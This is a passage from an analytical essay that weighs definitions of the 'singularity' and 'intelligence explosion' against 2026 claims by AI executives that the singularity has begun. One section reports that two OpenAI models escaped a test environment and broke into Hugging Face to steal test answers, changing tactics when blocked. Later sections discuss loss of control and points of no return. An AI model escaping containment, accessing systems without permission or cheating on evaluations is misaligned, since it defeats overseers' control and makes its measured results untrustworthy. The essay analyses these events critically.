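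Thorstad also examines the arguments for an explosion. He objects that the comparison with Turing comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is not evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Bostrom's argument treats the rate of improvement in AI as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, and predicts an explosion if effort is high while difficulty stays low. Thorstad accepts many of Bostrom's examples of early, easy gains, such as simplifying the first emulation of a brain, but finds no reason to think such gains would continue for long.

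These criticisms succeed against anyone who treats an explosion as close to certain, but they do not show that the concept is confused. Thorstad says what would have to grow, how much and for how long, and uses figures about drugs and transistors to argue against it. Nobody could do this for a singularity defined as a point beyond which we cannot predict the future.

### Three definitions and one decade

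A definition that people can check has to replace "explosion" with a number or a pattern. Current writers use at least three versions:

- *Compressed progress*: AI makes several years of progress, at its earlier pace, within a year or less.
- *Rising growth rate*: once AI does the research, its percentage growth rate goes on rising instead of jumping once.
- *Economic explosion*: world output grows many times faster than today, for instance by 30% a year instead of 3%.

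They can give different answers about the same events. Consider an imaginary decade loosely based on a scenario that Forethought calls "bumpy". AI normally becomes ten times as powerful each year, from better software and more computing power combined. In year 4, AI systems take over AI research. They find an extra thousandfold improvement in software, then run out of easy gains. Robots slowly spread through factories and begin to build more robots.

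| Year | AI progress, in years at the old pace | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 each year | 3% |
| 4 | 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 6 | 1 | 6% |
| 7 | 1 | 9% |
| 8 | 1 | 14% |
| 9 | 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 1 | 32% |

People could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether and when an explosion happened. Someone who looks for compressed progress would say it happened in year 4. Someone who requires a rising growth rate would say AI had no explosion, because its growth sped up once and then fell back. An economist who waits for 30% growth would date it to year 10. Chalmers might give a different answer, since his depends on whether the machines of year 4 were as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice, and neither column contains that information.

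Compressed progress is the easiest of the three to recognise while it is happening. But a company could meet the test by buying ten times as many chips, with people still doing all the research. A definition meant to capture Good's idea must therefore add that AI did most of the research. It also needs a measure and a baseline agreed in advance, or people will choose them afterwards to suit their conclusions.

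A rising growth rate comes closest to the idea of compounding gains, but growth can accelerate and still be slow. If growth is 1% one year, 1.1% the next and 1.2% the year after, its rate is rising, but nobody would call it an explosion. Forethought's working definition of an intelligence explosion requires only that the feedback loop make AI progress very fast. It treats acceleration as making an explosion more likely, not as part of the definition.

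Governments already measure world output, and it reflects how people live, but it is the measure furthest from Good's idea. Yudkowsky mentions a model of Hanson's in which companies run copies of human minds on computers and the economy doubles within months. That would be the greatest boom in history, but it would not require any mind more intelligent than a human.

These definitions suit different purposes, and none is the single correct one. The first is most useful to a laboratory deciding when to pause, the second to a mathematician and the third to a finance ministry. It is a mistake to show that one definition is met and then claim the consequences of another. The term "intelligence explosion" was supposed to remove this kind of ambiguity.

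### Keeping or retiring the word

Several authors gave up on the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes about an intelligence explosion instead, because he objected to the many senses of "singularity" and to its utopian associations with technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called their 2012 survey of the evidence *Intelligence Explosion*, although they worked at the Singularity Institute, which changed its own name the following year. Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute, explained in 2013 that people now often used "Singularity" to mean a general speed-up of the economy or technology, which is a different thesis from Good's.

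Others had used the word even more broadly. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, uses it for the disruption that any successful new technology causes. In that sense there have been dozens of singularities, including the replacement of film by digital cameras.

The word "singularity" also makes it easy to accept several claims as one. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) separates the claims that intelligence will explode, that the resulting machines will be unfriendly, and that all this is inevitable. Evidence for an explosion is not evidence for either of the other claims, and someone who says "I believe in the Singularity" might mean any combination of the three.

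AISafety.info, an introductory website, reports that AI alignment researchers now seldom use the word "singularity". They have replaced it with several terms, including *intelligence explosion*, which means Good's loop, and *hard takeoff*, which means a sudden transition to superintelligence, whatever causes it. The distinction is useful because some researchers think one could happen without the other. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, and Yudkowsky has come to think that human researchers might cause a sudden leap before machines start improving themselves.

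The newer term has faults too. "Explosion" suggests something violent and brief, though Good's loop could take years. It also names a cause rather than the turning point in history that "singularity" refers to. If machines overtook people at a steady pace and then ran the world, there would be no explosion, but human affairs could hardly continue as before. Someone with only the newer vocabulary could describe each part of that scenario but would have no word for the change that worried Ulam and von Neumann.

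This is the best reason to keep the old word, provided that writers say what they mean by it. Chalmers kept it for a different reason. He thought that a process that pushed speed and intelligence towards their physical limits in a short time would resemble a mathematical singularity closely enough to make the name "not altogether inappropriate". He was also personally attached to the word. When he first came across it in 1997, he was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point, and he was a little disappointed that later discussions had lost interest in that idea.

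## Has the singularity already begun, as some now say?

Chalmers allowed centuries for his singularity. Since 2025, several of the people who run AI companies have said that it is happening now.

In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay published on 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Most of what followed was milder. He called researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that this was not the same as a system updating its own code with no human help. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each new wonder soon becoming routine.

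Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists four statements that heads of technology companies made in 2026. In November, Bauschard (2026) added another in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, a newsletter post about that month's AI results.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia | Artificial general intelligence has in effect arrived |
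| 19 May | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" |
| 22 July | Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| 28 November | Stefan Bauschard | "We Are Already Entering the Singularity" |

Huang was talking about artificial general intelligence, which could exist without any singularity. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

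Musk and Altman spoke within days of OpenAI disclosing that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models were being tested on hacking skills, with the usual safeguards reduced. After escaping, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances that mentioned this break-in.

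Bauschard relied on mathematics instead. In one week of November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. Bauschard argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that people use some of it to build better AI, and that "singularity" always referred to this loop. The claim about the word's history is wrong, since Ulam's sentence doesn't mention such a loop, but it makes clear what Bauschard means by the word.

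Altman's remark was so short that reporters gave it different meanings. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to be about AI surpassing humans. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* describes Altman as saying that people are moving into the singularity gradually.

### The missing definition

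The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the speakers had defined "singularity". His complaint is fair for Musk's post and for Altman, who wrote about what the singularity would feel like but not what would count as one.

In an interview a few hours after his speech, Hassabis defined the singularity very broadly, saying that, as he interpreted the word, it "means the era that we're in". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, quotes him as adding that 2026 felt like the beginning, because AI agents and coding were starting to work properly. By that definition, nobody can deny that the singularity has begun.

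A shared definition of the singularity would not end every dispute about whether it has begun. For *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) interviewed two South African experts who agreed on the test but not on whether AI had passed it. A shared definition would still help, because each of the main definitions makes different facts relevant.

### Has prediction failed?

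If the singularity is the point where prediction fails, those who say it has already begun are right only if forecasters have recently become unable to predict some things they could predict before.

The strong claim, that nobody can know anything about what comes next, doesn't fit Altman's essay. After writing that humanity was past the event horizon, he forecast that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The first forecast has come true. In July 2026 he said that the singularity would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", which he would have no grounds for saying if the future had become unknowable.

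The weaker claim, that prediction has become harder, has some support. Bauschard points out that in August Anthropic reported a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and said it had not proved the hypothesis itself. Three months later, the company's mathematician released a proof of the whole hypothesis. Anyone who had taken the August result as a sign of slow, steady progress would have been badly wrong about the date. But Bauschard also cites Yudkowsky's remark that, for decades, this was the problem people most often named as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so they had foreseen the milestone even though they had not foreseen its timing.

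Experts who get a date wrong also usually choose a new one. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year, so they still placed it in the future.

Yearly forecasting tests could disprove the weaker claim. A few surprises in mathematics can't settle it, because people remember failed forecasts more than successful ones.

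### Are there minds beyond our understanding?

Under the second definition, the singularity has begun only if there is an AI system whose reasoning and character no group of people could understand, even with time and help. The break-in at Hugging Face, the event that supporters cite most, is evidence against the existence of such a system.

Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and the models changed tactics whenever they found a route blocked. Nobody followed this as it happened. Sean O hEigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the attack went on for days before OpenAI's staff realised that the model had reached the open internet. But the investigators could reconstruct the attack afterwards, and its aim, cheating on a test, was easy to understand.

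Of the people Shivam quotes from a Business Insider article, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. Barrat said the break-in showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Even if he is right, losing control of something is different from failing to understand it. Firefighters can lose control of a forest fire even when they know how it burns.

Some critics set odd requirements for the singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The economist Ajay Agrawal similarly objected that AI systems "do not want anything". Good's definition includes no such requirements. He hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a machine could surpass people at everything while pursuing only the goals they gave it.

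Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, dispute that machines can surpass people at all. They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, which AI models lack, and that there is "no single ladder" for both to climb. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

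They are right about the present, but their argument doesn't show that the question could never have an answer. In the decathlon, the scoring system can determine the winner if one athlete is better at running and another at throwing, but not if one of them wins all ten events. Likewise, a machine that beat the best people at nearly every task would count as superior on almost any measure of intelligence, whether or not it had a body.

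No AI system was close to that in the summer of 2026. On 24 July the best model scored 30.2% on a version of ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills from visual puzzles, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. People generally score close to 100%. Marcus listed ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-level discovery, and thought AI could do no more than two of them. He counted before the autumn's results in mathematics and might now have to raise the number. But producing great proofs, however many, would not make a machine better than people at nearly everything else.

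Anyone can refute the claim that machines are better at *everything* by finding one task that people still do better. The claim that they are better at "nearly everything" is harder to test unless both sides agree on a list of tasks beforehand.

### Has change become fast enough?

Kurzweil's definition requires technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Altman wrote in 2025 that the approach to superintelligence was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". A year later, Marcus wrote that companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again, and that the age of abundance Musk promises had not come. The productivity figures contain no evidence to the contrary.

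A defender can fairly say that a period may begin well before it transforms most people's lives. The Industrial Revolution was under way in Britain while most of the world's people still farmed by hand. But the defender needs some other sign that the period has started, and the steepness of the curve is not adequate evidence.

Altman himself explained why when he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", using this to reassure readers that the singularity would feel manageable. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science almost the same thing but drew the better conclusion that feeling close to a critical point is not evidence of being at one.

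The claim that the singularity has already begun is the hardest to refute now, because nobody can tell whether a change is irreversible until people have had time to try to reverse it.

### Is intelligence exploding?

The declarations are right in Good's sense only if AI is doing most of the work of improving AI and progress is much faster as a result. Hoque asks much the same question in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* and answers that a feedback loop is forming, but that people still build it, direct it and approve its results.

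There is evidence that it is forming. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to find better algorithms, including some for training Gemini. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, an AI model made training code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person made it run about four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety research and closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic reported that its models were still much worse at choosing goals for themselves.

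Riemer and Peter raise a different objection, that a model can't learn while it runs because engineers fix its internal numbers before releasing it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unchanged afterwards. This rules out a machine that rewrites itself as it thinks, but Good's loop needs only a machine that designs its successor. A breeder can likewise improve a line of dogs without changing any dog already born. Their stronger objection is that people still start every round of training.

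Bauschard's best example of knowledge that feeds back into AI is a new method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of an AI model. In October, OpenAI released a proof that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in a number of steps that grows no faster than about n^2.25. The previous record was about n^2.37. This is a great advance in theory, but it doesn't by itself make AI cheaper to train. The exponent describes how the work grows as the matrices become enormous, and the earlier record-breaking methods would save time only on matrices too large for any real computer.

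Model release dates are another possible sign. Shivam gives figures from Forbes for the time between Anthropic's leading models: 444 days, then 186, then 73, and about 60 on average during 2026. At first, each gap was about 40% as long as the one before, but the gaps then levelled off at about two months. If they had kept shrinking at the earlier rate, the next two would have been about 29 and 12 days, and all the gaps after the 73-day one would have added up to only seven weeks. Ord's theorem requires ever shorter rounds like these for an infinity. Release dates are a crude measure, since a company can call almost any update a new model, but they don't show a runaway.

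The AI researcher Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed what he had said. He pointed out to Business Insider that Altman had recently spoken of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy told the same outlet that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". O hEigeartaigh also thinks recursive self-improvement has not arrived, although he accepts Hassabis's phrase about the foothills.

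The evidence from 2026 therefore supports "larval" much better than "in". This would also be the easiest claim to disprove, by looking for compressed progress against a measure and baseline agreed in advance.

### A horizon that nobody notices

All these tests assume that people could tell if the singularity had begun. Bostrom suggested to Business Insider that they might not be able to. He compared it to falling into a black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

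The comparison is a good reply to the argument that the singularity can't have begun because life seems normal. But it gives no reason to think the singularity has begun, since life would seem just as normal to a traveller nowhere near a black hole. Bostrom did not use the comparison to support Altman. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from experience. He said that using them was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

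The comparison also shifts the question from prediction to escape. Nobody who crosses a black hole's horizon can turn back, so the equivalent would be a date after which nobody could stop or reverse the development of AI. Marcus thinks that date has not come, because people could still shut the systems down if they wanted to. But in July more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If no company will stop alone and governments never make them stop together, AI development might pass the point of no return because of political failure rather than a technical advance.

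The point of no return might also be impossible to date at the time. The exact position of a black hole's event horizon depends on what falls in later, so no measurement at one moment can locate it. Whether people could still have turned back in 2026 may likewise depend on what they try afterwards.

In the black hole analogy, a traveller who has crossed the horizon can't turn back but has not yet reached the singularity at the centre. Altman therefore made two different claims when he said in 2025 that humanity was past the horizon and in 2026 that it was in the singularity.

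### Is a gentle singularity still a turning point?

A turning point needs a difference between before and after, but it doesn't need a visible break. Latin gradually became French, and probably no generation thought it spoke a different language from its parents. Yet a Roman could not have understood Molière. Vinge's soft takeoff and Kurzweil's smooth curves allow for such a transition.

So a gentle singularity makes sense if someone says what will be different afterwards. Altman suggested some possible changes, such as robots that build more robots and AI that does ten years of research in one. These would be enormous changes, but he described them as things that might still happen. If they are the turning point, it had not happened by June 2025, however gradual the change. If the turning point is instead the arrival of useful AI tools, it has already happened, but it is a much smaller event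 than the one Good and Vinge had in mind.

Altman's essay ends with the hope that people will "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". An exponential has no special point, so the only possible turning point in this sentence is superintelligence. At the start of the essay, he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, not that it had already built it.

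Hassabis's usage has moved further from the original. Foothills are the beginning of a mountain range, so his speech suggested that the main event was still ahead. He later explained the phrase in a way that applied the word "singularity" to the present. In June he combined the two ideas, predicting that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Kurzweil had also called the Singularity a period rather than a moment, but he said what would happen in it and gave a date, so his prediction could be proved wrong.

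By November "singularity" had become a general label for the age of AI. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity", quotes six well-known people on AI's values, brain implants and machine consciousness, but none of the quotations contains the word. Used this way, "singularity" is a name for a period, like "the space age", rather than a claim to prove or disprove.

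Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the singularity is a gradual change during which daily life seems normal, each new AI capability may count as another sign of it, and it is hard to think of anything that would count against it. Vinge made a riskier prediction in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, now four years away.
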